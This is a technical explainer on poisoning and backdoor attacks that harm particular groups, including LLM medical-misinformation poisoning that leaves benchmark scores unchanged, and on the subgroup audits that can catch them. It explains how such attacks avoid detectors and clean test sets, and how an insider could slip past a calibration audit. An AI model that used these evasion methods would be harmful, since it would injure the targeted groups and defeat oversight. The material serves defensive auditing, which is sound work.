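The best predictor of how easily a group could be poisoned was how much worse the model had to fit the clean data as a whole to get that group wrong. If a group sits among similar people with the same outcome, the boundary can't move past it without misclassifying them too, so their records make the attack harder. A group that stands apart can be misclassified with little effect on anyone else. This pattern held in synthetic data and in 2,736 attacks on census groups. The easiest groups to poison therefore tend to be the ones whose errors affect overall accuracy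 least. A developer can estimate this loss of fit for each recorded group and use it to decide whose labels to check by hand.

### Poisoning aimed at the gap between groups

An attacker may want to widen the gap between two groups, which can involve favouring one as well as harming the other. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) tried to do this while preserving overall accuracy. They attacked four common types of model on each of three data sets: German credit records, a survey of drug use, and COMPAS, a set of US criminal records for predicting reoffending. They compared outcomes for men and women.

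The table gives the percentage-point changes in accuracy and in the demographic parity gap when the attacker adds as many poisoned records as the original data contained.

| Model | German credit: accuracy / gap | Drug use: accuracy / gap | COMPAS: accuracy / gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −41.0 / +27.3 | −40.5 / +77.6 | −41.9 / +77.6 |
| Logistic regression | −23.5 / +78.2 | −24.4 / +78.7 | −28.1 / +76.8 |
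| Decision tree | −21.5 / +63.7 | −20.5 / +57.5 | −30.6 / +77.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | −18.5 / +15.2 | −24.9 / +67.2 | −4.4 / +11.4 |

The disparities are very large, but accuracy also fell by at least 18 points in eleven of the twelve combinations, which a developer would notice at once. The exception, nearest neighbours on COMPAS, also had the smallest increase in the gap. Chan and Tong describe the attack as needing a small fraction of poisoned data, but these results come from doubling the training set.

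They also measured the equalized odds difference. For a lender, this means comparing the groups' approval rates among applicants who would repay, then among those who would default, and taking the larger gap. The difference reached its maximum of 1 in four of the twelve combinations.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable at such extremes. The most unequal classifier possible gives a positive prediction to everyone in one group and to nobody in the other. Based on Chan and Tong's group figures, it would be right about 61.5% of the time on the German data, 59% on the drug use data and 51% on COMPAS. On the German and COMPAS data, giving everyone the same prediction would be more accurate (70% and 55%).

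An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to accept a smaller disparity. Chan and Tong compared their attack with older ones, including a variant that selects for accuracy. With logistic regression on COMPAS, that variant widened the demographic parity gap by 15.5 points while accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. This comes much closer than any result in the table to changing group outcomes without changing overall accuracy. But the variant was unreliable, and narrowed the gap in seven of the twelve combinations.

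Chan and Tong say the attack may go unnoticed if nobody actively monitors fairness for the attacked group. The older variant barely changed accuracy on COMPAS, so whether anyone notices it depends on that monitoring.

### Language models with unchanged benchmark scores

Newer evidence comes from large language models, which learn from huge collections of text. Developers judge these models partly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The subgroup at risk here is a set of questions on one subject, and the people harmed are those who ask them. A benchmark score is an average over many subjects, so if the benchmark has few or no questions on that subject, errors there will barely change the score, if at all.

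In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular training data set. They replaced 0.001% of its tokens (words and word fragments) with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025), harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. The effect is modest compared with the damage in the image experiments, but the share of altered data is also hundreds of times smaller.

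The same pattern can occur without tampering with training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights could insert false biomedical facts while the model performed as before on other biomedical tasks. A supplier could do this to a finished model, and the buyer would find no trace of it in the training records.

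Later evidence suggests that attacks sometimes do change benchmark scores, though only slightly. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) compares versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o further trained on either clean or poisoned examples for three tasks, concerning vaccines, drugs and recommendations for medical tests. It describes the versions' scores on three medical benchmarks as similar, and most of the gaps are under 4 points.

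But two of the gaps are too large to attribute to chance. On MedMCQA, the model trained on poisoned vaccine data scored 69.9%, against 73.6% for its clean counterpart. On PubMedQA, the model trained on poisoned drug data scored 61.2%, against 67.7%. Each gap is more than three times its standard error, assuming the two scores in each pair are independent. A hospital that buys a model usually has no clean counterpart to compare it with, and could not tell from a score of 69.9% alone that anything was wrong. Comparing the model with a version from before the suspect training could reveal a drop in the score, but not which subject was affected.

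Checking the model's answers is more direct. Alber and colleagues screened their models' output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. The review reports that the screen had 91.9% recall and 81.3% precision, so it missed about one in twelve harmful answers, and roughly one in five of its alarms was false. A larger share of alarms would be false where harmful answers are rarer than in the test. But because the screen doesn't depend on an average, it can catch a false answer about a vaccine even if the model gets every other subject right.

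## Why do backdoors tied to a group pass tests on clean data?

When someone poisons training data without adding a backdoor, the model treats the attacked group badly on every input, so a test broken down by group can expose the damage. Xue and colleagues ran such an attack on a classifier of toxic comments, and the accuracy gap between comments on Jewish topics and other comments grew from 2.7 points to 75.8. A backdoor avoids this exposure because it stays inactive until the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A backdoor tied to a group changes a decision only when the input contains the trigger and the case belongs to the target group.

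Suppose a supplier has built such a backdoor into the lender's model, which now rejects 85% of group B applicants whose applications contain the trigger. The approval rates would be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 50% | 50% |
| With the trigger | 50% | 15% |

The lender's test set comes from ordinary past applications, so it covers only the first row. Splitting the results by group shows 50% for both groups. Splitting them further by age or postcode doesn't help, because the lender doesn't record the trigger as a feature. A larger test set doesn't help either if none of the added cases contains the trigger.

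### Experiments since 2022

An early version of the attack targeted federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results. *Un-Fair Trojan* (Furth, Khreishah and colleagues, 2022) increased the demographic parity gap by up to 30% without a significant loss of accuracy. The attacker was powerful, with access to a participant's model and the ability to replace the shared one.

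Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) assumed in *TrojFair* that the attacker could tamper with some of the training data but nothing else. They attacked image classifiers, targeting women in photographs of faces, patients with dark skin and patients under 20. They first confirmed that an ordinary backdoor does not discriminate. On the face photographs, it worked on more than 99% of triggered images of either sex, and the accuracy gap between the sexes stayed below 1 point.

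In all six combinations of model and data, the group-conditioned version succeeded on at least 88.77% of triggered images from the target group and at most 22% of those from other groups. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 0.44 points on average. The accuracy gap between groups on clean images changed by at most 0.6 points in five combinations. In the sixth, it rose from 4.8 to 6.7 points, which a careful developer might have questioned, but only if they had a clean model for comparison.

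*BadFair*, the attack that Xue and colleagues developed for text, had similar results on nine combinations of model and data. On average, it succeeded on more than 85% of triggered inputs from the target group. On clean data, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 2.6 points and the accuracy gap grew by less than 1 point. With the trigger present, the gap was 43 to 79 points.

The demographic parity gap on clean data did rise for the toxic comments, from 14.3 points to 18.5, but a developer without a clean model for comparison would learn little from this either.

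More recent work has extended the attack to systems that retrieve documents and then write an answer based on them. *Your RAG is Unfair* (Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) describes BiasRAG, an attack that combines a backdoor in the search component with documents planted in the collection. The paper reports that the attack had a high success rate, the systems still gave useful answers, and standard fairness evaluations did not detect it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, describes an attack on fairness that uses only planted documents. In both cases, an operator who logs the retrieved documents can inspect them as well as the model.

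Operators also can't rely on retraining to remove a backdoor. *Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, 2026) tested this on models that handle both images and text. After two further rounds of training on a set of skin images, the triggered accuracy gaps from TrojFair and BadFair had shrunk to single digits. The gap from the paper's own attack was still above 27 points, while clean accuracy exceeded 95% and the clean gap was below 1.5 points. One common form of retraining, which mixes in old examples so that the model doesn't forget them, made this attack stronger.

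### Which detectors did researchers try?

Most of the tests used detectors that reconstruct a trigger from the finished model. These detectors search for a small pattern that pushes many inputs into the same class, and flag the model if they find one. A group-conditioned trigger doesn't have this effect on most inputs, because most come from outside the target group.

Xue and colleagues tested two of these detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, on 50 clean models and 50 with each kind of backdoor. PICCOLO caught 49 of the 50 models with an ordinary backdoor that uses rare words, and DBS caught all 50. Of the 50 models with BadFair, PICCOLO caught 6 and DBS caught 9. Both detectors raised few false alarms, so a warning was useful evidence of a backdoor, but passing either test was little assurance that a model was clean.

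The obvious remedy, which both teams tried, is to search for a trigger separately within each group. This assumes that the defender knows which attribute the attacker used, though not which group. Zheng and colleagues adapted a detector called Neural Cleanse to do this. Across their three data sets, it flagged 21 of 30 backdoored models but also 19 of 30 clean ones, hardly better than guessing. The group-wise version of PICCOLO classified 14 of 20 models correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that the method works.

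Luo and Shu tested two other kinds of defence. Spectral signatures pick out training records whose internal representation in the model is unusual, and fine-pruning removes parts of the network that ordinary inputs rarely activate. Both reduced the triggered gap without eliminating it.

### What becomes visible in use?

A backdoor harms nobody until triggers appear in live inputs, and then the operator's own records contain the harm. If a share f of a group's inputs contains the trigger and the attack success rate is s, then roughly

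fall in the group's live accuracy = f × s

If a trigger works 85% of the time, putting it in 5% of a group's inputs lowers the group's accuracy by about 4 points, and putting it in 0.1% lowers it by less than 0.1 point. In the 5% case, the lender's accuracy for group B would fall by 4.25 points, nearly five times the monthly figure's standard deviation of 0.9 points. Overall accuracy would fall by only 0.85 points, within the three-standard-deviation limit of 1.2 points. The lender would therefore detect this attack by monitoring each group's accuracy, but usually not by monitoring overall accuracy alone.

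The formula gives an upper estimate, because some triggered inputs really do belong in the attacker's chosen class, and the model would have misclassified others without the trigger. In the TrojFair experiment on faces, the attack's success rate was 97%, but the model classified only 72% of clean images correctly, so a trigger could have lowered accuracy by at most about 72 points.

The lender rejects half of group B's applicants without any trigger, so a trigger that raises the rejection rate to 85% removes 35 approvals per 100 triggered applications. The approval rate is more reliable than accuracy in live monitoring, because accuracy depends on estimates for rejected applicants.

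| Share of B's applications with the trigger | Triggered applications a month | Fall in B's accuracy (upper estimate) | Fall in B's approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.09 points | 0.04 points |
| 1% | 20 | 0.85 points | 0.35 points |
| 5% | 100 | 4.25 points | 1.75 points |
| 20% | 400 | 17 points | 7 points |

Group B's monthly approval rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. With the alarm limit at three standard deviations, the trigger would have to appear in nearly 10% of B's applications, about 190 a month, to have an even chance of setting off an alarm in any one month. It would have to appear in 57% of them to cut B's approval rate from 50% to 30%, and group monitoring would detect a cut of that size at once.

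Live monitoring by group can therefore detect a backdoor used on a substantial share of a group's cases. For this lender, that share is somewhere between 3% and 10%, depending on which figure it monitors. If the trigger appears in one application in a thousand, two people a month may lose a loan without any visible change in the rates. To find that attack, the lender has to inspect the inputs or the model.

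Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that searching inputs for outliers is not enough, because triggered inputs may look much like clean ones. A lender can at least remove some places where a trigger could hide, for example by rounding the requested amount and putting all addresses in one format before scoring.

Attackers can't always control how often a trigger appears. *FIDA* (2026), a study of attacks on face recognition, considers triggers that resemble ordinary features such as glasses, lip colour or facial hair. Some people would set these off by accident. The study did not measure how often this happens, but a common feature would also appear in an ordinary test set. The test data would then not be free of the trigger, and the attack would be easier to find.

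Monitoring live outcomes does not reveal an attack that exploits a bias the model already has and leaves everyone else's decisions unchanged. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, attacked a filter for indecent images in this way. By altering the images they submitted, they made the filter classify faces by ethnicity, with an accuracy of up to 86% on two equally large classes. For age and gender, the accuracy was about 65%. They call this a backdoor, although it does not change the filter's training data or weights.

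The filter's other users get the same results as before, and comparing its weights with those of a trusted copy would show no difference. Finding one suitable alteration can take about 26 million queries, which leaves a trace in the query log. Cerreta and Costa suggest monitoring for query patterns like this but did not test it. In their tests, mild blurring, shifting, compression and brightening of the images lowered the attack's accuracy by at most 2.1 points.

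Their experiment also complicates the search for backdoors. In all 12 runs on ethnicity, the search ended with white faces in the filter's indecent category, which suggests that the filter was already biased. If a model that nobody has tampered with can respond to a pattern differently for different groups, finding such a response does not prove that someone planted it.

### What does the undetectability theorem rule out?

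Better detectors might seem to be only a matter of time, but there is a mathematical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, considered a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. They proved two results about what a dishonest company could do:

- **With query access only.** Assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect by querying the model. Without the secret key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.
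- **With full access.** Assume that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Then for one training method, random Fourier features, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data.

Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumptions. Networks built with random Fourier features are very simple, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports extending the guarantee to modern transformer and convolutional networks. An earlier extension to some language models relies on much heavier cryptography, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes that extension as far from practical.

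If an efficiently computed figure, such as group B's approval rate on ordinary applications, differed noticeably between the backdoored model and a clean one, it could be used to detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. So no such figure can differ noticeably for any group, and a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier can't gain assurance by adding more of them to the acceptance tests.

Undetectability is a much weaker guarantee for live outcomes, because its definition requires that triggered inputs almost never occur in the ordinary data. Once somebody starts submitting them, the live data are no longer ordinary, and the backdoor's effect depends on how often triggered inputs occur multiplied by how often they succeed, as with any other backdoor. Each successful attack also gives the operator an input on which the original and backdoored models disagree, which no search could find.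 An operator who kept a trusted copy of the original model could run the same application through it and see a different decision.

Whoever holds the key to the backdoor in the theorem can change the decision on any input, regardless of group. They could harm group B by altering only its members' files. B's live approval rate would then fall, even though a perfect test for whether the model treats altered files from A and B differently would find nothing.

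TrojFair and BadFair don't have this cryptographic protection, because they enter the model through poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought such backdoors would probably not be undetectable in their sense. Kaneko (2026) has since proved a related limit in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If the rule that activates a backdoor reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned records, a defender with full access to the model can reconstruct that rule by repeating the attacker's training procedure on as many labelled examples as the attacker used.

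Kaneko stresses that reconstruction is a different task from detection. It needs examples, which could come from sources such as deliberate attempts to break the model or the investigation of an incident. For a group-conditioned backdoor, the examples would have to include triggered cases from both groups, because group membership is part of the rule. A lender whose group monitoring had raised an alarm might collect enough of them. A lender that received only two triggered applications a month would need a long time to do so, and might not recognise them.

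### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that screens tax returns for fraud. The model is 90% accurate, but its supplier has hidden in it a list of disfavoured people whom it will nearly always send for audit, so that their identity serves as the trigger. The paper compares methods that remove a backdoor, whether or not anyone can detect it, to washing hands without first checking for germs, which does no harm if there are none.

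The method comes from older work on programs that correct themselves. For example, a program that adds numbers might give wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, one can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. Repeating this many times with different values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if nobody knows which sums the program gets wrong.

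For a predictive model, the defender similarly queries a set of random cases whose answers together determine the answer for the case of interest. Each query on its own looks like an ordinary draw from the population, where the model is nearly always uncorrupted. Combining the answers works only if the true outcomes have a suitable structure. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it works when the outcomes are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, and they have a separate method for a class that includes shallow decision trees. These are assumptions about the world, so a dishonest supplier can't undermine them. Data would have to show whether loan repayments come close enough to any of these forms, and the researchers call their results preliminary evidence for real systems.

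A simpler approach is to run the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise, and average the answers. The 2022 paper showed that this neutralises a backdoor if the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change, and a supplier can corrupt the answers for a disfavoured person and everyone with a similar file. The 2024 method avoids this weakness because it spreads its queries over the whole population.

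That spread may create a problem for small groups, because the cleaned answers are guaranteed to be accurate only on average. If repayment follows a linear formula for most applicants but a different pattern for 1%, the method could replace correct decisions about that 1% with wrong ones and still meet its guarantee. Group-level accuracy needs checking both before and after the cleaning.

### Screening that removes honest records

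Defences that screen the training data for unusual records can also harm small or atypical groups, because legitimate records from these groups often look unusual too. Bi and colleagues warn that such screening can disproportionately exclude these records, and that a defence may mistake ordinary differences between groups for an attack.

An overall figure would not show this, just as it does not show the attack. Suppose the lender's screening removes 2% of group A's records and 10% of group B's. The records removed from B probably include those of the members for whom the model's predictions were already least reliable, and the retrained model may make more mistakes about them. Yet if the training data have the same mix as the applications, the screening removes only 3.6% of all records, which may seem a small loss for the added security.

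Bi and colleagues recommend reporting both attack success and the performance of defences for each subgroup. Such figures are still scarce, and *FIDA* lists the false-alarm rates of backdoor defences for different groups as still to be measured. A lender can already count how many records its screening removes from each group before it retrains the model.

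## When do subgroup tests find the change?

The simplest remedy is to compute each figure separately for every group, which engineers call disaggregating it. Once the lender does this, the manipulation is plain: it approves 55% of group A and 30% of group B. If both groups really had a 50% chance of approval, the difference between their monthly rates would vary by chance with a standard error of

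√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/8,000 + 1/2,000)) = 0.0125, or 1.25 percentage points

The actual gap of 25 points is 20 standard errors, a z-score of 20. Chance produces a z-score beyond 2 about one time in twenty and almost never produces one of 20. Even one day's applications, about 267 from A and 67 from B, would give a z-score of 3.7.

Few harmed groups are as easy to test as B, because B is large, the cut is deep, and the lender already knows which two groups to compare.

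### How many cases does a test need?

Suppose a group's approval rate falls from 50% to 45%. The lender sets its alarm so that a group whose rate hasn't changed triggers it only 5% of the time. It also wants a statistical power of 80%, meaning that a real fall of this size triggers the alarm four times out of five.

The fall then has to cover the distance from the baseline to the alarm line, which is 1.96 standard errors, plus another 0.84 standard errors so that 80% of samples land beyond the line. With n cases in the group,

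0.05 = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.45 × 0.55)) ÷ √n

n = (0.98 + 0.42)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 780

This assumes the lender knows the baseline exactly. If it estimates the baseline from an earlier sample of the same size, it needs about 1,560 cases in each period.

Testing many groups raises the required n. With 1,000 groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the lender would get about 50 false alarms a month when nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. Each test then uses a threshold of 0.005%, so the critical value rises from 1.96 to 4.06 and n rises to about 2,400. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of groups and for a deeper cut.

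| Groups tested | Cases needed if the rate falls from 50% to 45% | Cases needed if it falls from 50% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 47 |
| 10 | 1,300 | 80 |
| 100 | 1,900 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 2,400 | 150 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 240 |

Testing a million groups instead of a thousand requires only modestly more data, because the amount needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) describes the same logarithmic dependence for a more demanding kind of audit. The size of the harmed group matters far more. Group B's 2,000 monthly applications are plenty for a single test, but if the lender tests 1,000 groups, it would detect a 5-point fall in B in only about two months out of three.

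A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the groups' p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank × 5% ÷ the number of groups. It flags that group and all those before it. If 50 of 1,000 groups are flagged, the threshold is 0.25% instead of Bonferroni's 0.005%, and detecting a 5-point fall takes about 1,500 cases instead of 2,400. The procedure therefore helps most when many groups are harmed. If a manipulator targets only one group, that group's p-value still has to meet the Bonferroni threshold.

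Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, recommend limiting the false discovery rate (the expected share of flags that are false) when flagging groups, because a false flag only leads to an unnecessary investigation. They applied this method to the COMPAS risk tool, searching records on 6,781 defendants for combinations of race, sex and age in which people who did not reoffend were labelled high-risk at a rate more than 5 percentage points above average. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, the method flagged nearly every subgroup of defendants under 25.

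They apply a higher standard when declaring groups safe, since one false certificate could leave people exposed to harm. To meet it, they resample the data many times and measure how far the worst group's figure strays by chance. This method accounts for overlap between groups, so it loses less statistical power than a Bonferroni correction. Certification still takes a lot of data. In one of their simulations, the share of acceptable groups they could certify rose from 14.5% with 100 cases to 70.9% with 1,600. A lender whose subgroup tests raise no alarm may have too few cases to detect the harm.

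With very many cases, the opposite problem arises, because tests flag even small gaps. At a million applications a month, a gap of a quarter of a point between A and B would be statistically significant. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) therefore tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance that the auditor sets beforehand. In large samples, the paper's certification test wrongly declares a violation at most 5% of the time. It catches 64% of violations that lie two standard errors beyond the tolerance.

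They also offer a screening version for early warnings. With their example settings, it catches 74% of these violations but raises an alarm 12.6% of the time when the gap exactly equals the tolerance. By the same formulas, an ordinary one-sided test with that false-alarm rate would catch 80%, so a lender that wants earlier warnings would probably do better to accept more false alarms from the ordinary test. With either test, a manipulator who knows the tolerance can widen the gap up to that limit.

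### Harm between the listed groups

A lender can test every group on its list with ample data and still miss the harm. Suppose its applicants divide equally by sex and by age, and someone changes the approval rates to these:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Men | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A dashboard that lists sex and age separately won't show the change, however many applications come in. This is a milder version of the race-and-sex example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, which named the pattern after the drawing of electoral boundaries to favour one side. The lender can find the change just by crossing the two features. Each combination of sex and age has 2,500 applicants, so a test on any one of them would give a z-score of about 20.

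Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 complete profiles, with fewer than ten of the lender's monthly applicants in each on average. Including groups that leave some features open, such as "women under 40, whatever their job", brings the total to 59,048. An ordinary computer can check that many groups, but 40 features would define about 12 billion billion.

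### Why is a complete search hard?

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* makes the problem precise by scoring each subgroup as

score = subgroup's share of all cases × distance between its approval rate and the overall rate

Group B scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 after the manipulation. Weighting by size stops tiny groups with erratic rates from dominating the search, but it also discounts severe harm to small groups. If the lender rejected every applicant in a group that made up 1% of the total, the score would be 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, the same as for a 2.5-point cut in group B.

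The auditor has to find a subgroup with a high score within a rich class, such as all combinations of protected features. The paper proves that this is equivalent to a known problem called weak agnostic learning. In that problem, a learner has to find a rule in a given class that predicts labels somewhat better than a coin toss, even if no rule in the class predicts them well. For an auditor, the labels are the lender's decisions, and the rules may use only the protected features.

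The lender example shows why the two problems match. Before the manipulation, the lender approves half of each group, so knowing an applicant's group does not help to guess the decision. After the manipulation, someone who guesses "approved" for A and "rejected" for B is right for 55% of A and 70% of B, or 58% of all applicants. Conversely, if the lender approves half of all applications, any rule that guesses decisions better than chance picks out a group whose approval rate differs from the average.

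Learning theorists had already proved that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve agnostic learning on every data set in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This holds even for simple classes such as combinations of yes-or-no features or weighted points systems. The same limit applies to auditing, so no fast method is guaranteed to find the harmed subgroup in every data set, and a search that finds nothing does not prove that no subgroup was harmed. More data would not help, because the obstacle is computing time.

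The equivalence also helps auditors, because it holds for each data set separately. Practitioners routinely use regression, boosting and neural networks to learn rules that are intractable to learn in the worst case. If one of these methods can predict the decisions from protected features on the lender's data, the lender can use it to audit those decisions.

In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested this on four real data sets, with linear regression as the search method. They also trained models to be fair on one protected feature at a time. On three of the four data sets, these models left much larger subgroup disparities than models trained against the search. In data on crime in 1,994 US communities, the worst subgroup the search found initially scored 0.026 on false positives, equivalent to a 26-point difference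 for a tenth of the population. Retraining cut the score below 0.005, while the model's error rate rose from 12% to 16%.

To check whether the search was missing any disparities, the researchers limited it to two protected features and exhaustively tested 400 subgroups. At the start, 61% of the subgroups had disparity scores above 0.02. After 1,301 rounds of searching and retraining, none scored above 0.0028, so the search had not missed a large disparity on this small problem. On a data set about incomes, however, the procedure had not converged after about 180,000 rounds.

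These results concern accidental disparities, but a manipulator can choose a pattern that a particular search method misses. Linear regression on sex and age would not detect the pattern in the table of four cells, because neither feature predicts approval by itself. An auditor who added the product of sex and age as an input would find it. A manipulator who knew this could make the pattern depend on three features instead.

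### Scanning for the worst subgroup

Subset scanning, a technique from disease surveillance, searches a larger class of subgroups. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) defines a subgroup by one or more values of each feature, such as three of five age bands combined with two of five regions. Four features with five values each give 31⁴, or about 920,000 subgroups, and a fifth feature raises this to about 29 million.

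The scan compares observed outcomes with the probabilities that a model predicted. For each subgroup, it calculates how much better the data fit if the odds of the outcome in that subgroup are all multiplied by some constant q. The resulting score is a log-likelihood ratio, which grows with both the size of the subgroup and the size of the discrepancy. The search works as follows:

1. Start from a random subgroup and pick one feature.
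2. Hold the other features fixed and find the set of values of this feature that gives the highest score. The values can be ranked so that the best set always comes from the top of the ranking, which leaves about five sets to check instead of 31.
3. Do the same for the other features in turn until the score stops rising, then repeat from new random starts.
4. Simulate many data sets in which the predicted probabilities are correct, run the whole scan on each, and record the highest score. The real score is significant at the 5% level if it beats 95% of the simulated ones.

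Step 4 takes care of multiple testing, because each simulated scan has the same opportunity to find a coincidence among all the subgroups.

A lender could use this method before repayments come in by scanning approvals, with the expected probabilities taken from its decisions in earlier months. Group B, with 600 approvals where the lender expected 1,000, would score 165. The same proportional cut in a group of 100 would score only 8, and the table of sample sizes suggests that a scan of a million candidate groups would miss it.

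Zhang and Neill tested the scan by changing the odds for 100 simulated cases. The lasso, a standard regression method, did better than the scan when all 100 cases shared one combination of two or three feature values. When the cases spanned several related combinations, the scan detected the change about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for the lasso.

The scan also found that a model overestimated the risk of 825 borrowers in real credit data. These borrowers had used more than 15% of their credit limit and had paid at least once 30 to 59 days late, at least once 60 to 89 days late and at least once 90 or more days late. The model predicted that 90% of them would become seriously delinquent, but only 79% did. The group made up 1.7% of the data but 470 of the 496 borrowers that the model ranked as riskiest. After a correction to their odds, only 286 of them would have ranked that high.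 On held-out data, the errors in such findings went in the same direction but were smaller, which is typical of a search that picks the most extreme case.

A lender may want to know whether a protected group fares worse than similar people outside it. In *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023) adapted the scan to compare each subgroup of a protected class with the equivalent subgroup outside the class. In simulations, the adapted scan located biases hidden in part of a protected class more accurately than the regression search by Kearns and colleagues and one other auditing tool. When the bias affected the whole class, the regression search did about as well as the adapted scan on one of the two kinds of bias tested, and the other tool did about as well on both.

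On COMPAS, the scan flagged Black men. Among men who did not reoffend, the tool labelled 44% of Black defendants and 19% of others high-risk. For men and women together, the figures were 42% and 20%. A scan of error rates can also raise false alarms. In the simulations, it flagged subgroups whose true rate of the outcome was higher, even though the model's probabilities for them were correct.

### Checking the scores themselves

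Multicalibration audits examine scores instead of decisions. A score is calibrated if, among applicants to whom the model gives a 50% chance of repaying, half do repay. A model is multicalibrated if this holds at every score within every group in a specified collection. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* measures the failure as the error of the worst group:

error = the maximum over groups g of Σᵥ |E[g(x) × 1{p(x) = v} × (v − y)]|

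Here g(x) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, 1{p(x) = v} selects applicants with score v, and y is 1 if the applicant repays. A stricter version, which *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) calls swap multicalibration error, picks the worst group separately at each score, so it would add up harms that fall on different groups at different scores.

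Suppose the lender's model gives 4,000 applicants a 50% chance of repaying, and half of them would repay. The 4,000 include 3,000 applicants from A, of whom 45% would repay, and 1,000 from B, of whom 65% would. The score is calibrated overall but understates B's chances by 15 percentage points. B's 1,000 applicants make up a tenth of the month's total, so B's error at this score is 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015.

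An insider can avoid this audit by leaving the scores alone and raising the cut-off for group B. B's approval rate would fall, but the scores would still be accurate, so the audit would find nothing. The audit can also pass a model that has stopped distinguishing between members of B. Half of B is creditworthy, so a model that gives every member a score of 50% is perfectly calibrated for B as a whole. The auditor would need to check smaller groups within B to notice. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) makes the related point that earlier work often assumed the groups an audit checks are the same as the groups its guarantee covers, and that complete verification may be feasible only for a finite list of groups.

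Small samples also inflate the measured error. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) uses artificial data with known true probabilities. Even those probabilities, whose real error is zero, showed a positive estimated error at every sample size. The formula adds up absolute values, so chance differences at different scores can't cancel. If a perfectly calibrated model spread 100 members of a group evenly over ten score bands, chance alone would produce an average error of about 10 points within the bands. For 2,000 members, it would be about 2 points. The auditor should therefore compare the measured error with what a perfectly calibrated model would produce in a sample of that size.

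### Where did performance fall, and why?

A lender that finds a harmed group still has to work out what happened to it. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a framework for doing both. The user sets a minimum subgroup size and the smallest fall in performance that would matter.

The "where" stage tests whether performance has fallen by that much in any subgroup that large. SHIFT splits the data in two and uses one part to train models that predict the error rate for each kind of case before and after the change. The cases whose predicted error rate rose by more than the tolerance become the candidate subgroup. SHIFT then uses the other part to test whether the rise in that subgroup is real. Because this data played no role in choosing the subgroup, the test needs no correction for the thousands of subgroups SHIFT might have picked.

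Using half the data to search for an affected group and the other half to test it can reduce the number of cases needed. Detecting a cut from 50% to 30% takes 47 cases in a single test, so an equal split needs 94, compared with 240 for a Bonferroni correction across a million groups. This advantage depends on the search finding the right people, because every unaffected person in the candidate group makes the measured fall smaller.

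SHIFT runs this stage separately for two possible causes, covariate shift and outcome shift (concept drift). In a covariate shift, a larger share of cases are of a kind the model predicts less accurately. In an outcome shift, the same kind of case now turns out differently.

The "how" stage looks for the features responsible. For each feature or set of features, SHIFT tests whether a shift in those features alone could account for the fall in every subgroup. If the test cannot rule this out, SHIFT lists the features as a possible explanation for a person to investigate.

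In simulations with 8,000 cases before the change and 8,000 after, SHIFT detected an outcome shift confined to a subgroup 56% of the time. Two standard tests for differences between distributions detected it 26% and 6% of the time. SHIFT detected a covariate shift 94% of the time, compared with 46% for the better of the two standard tests.

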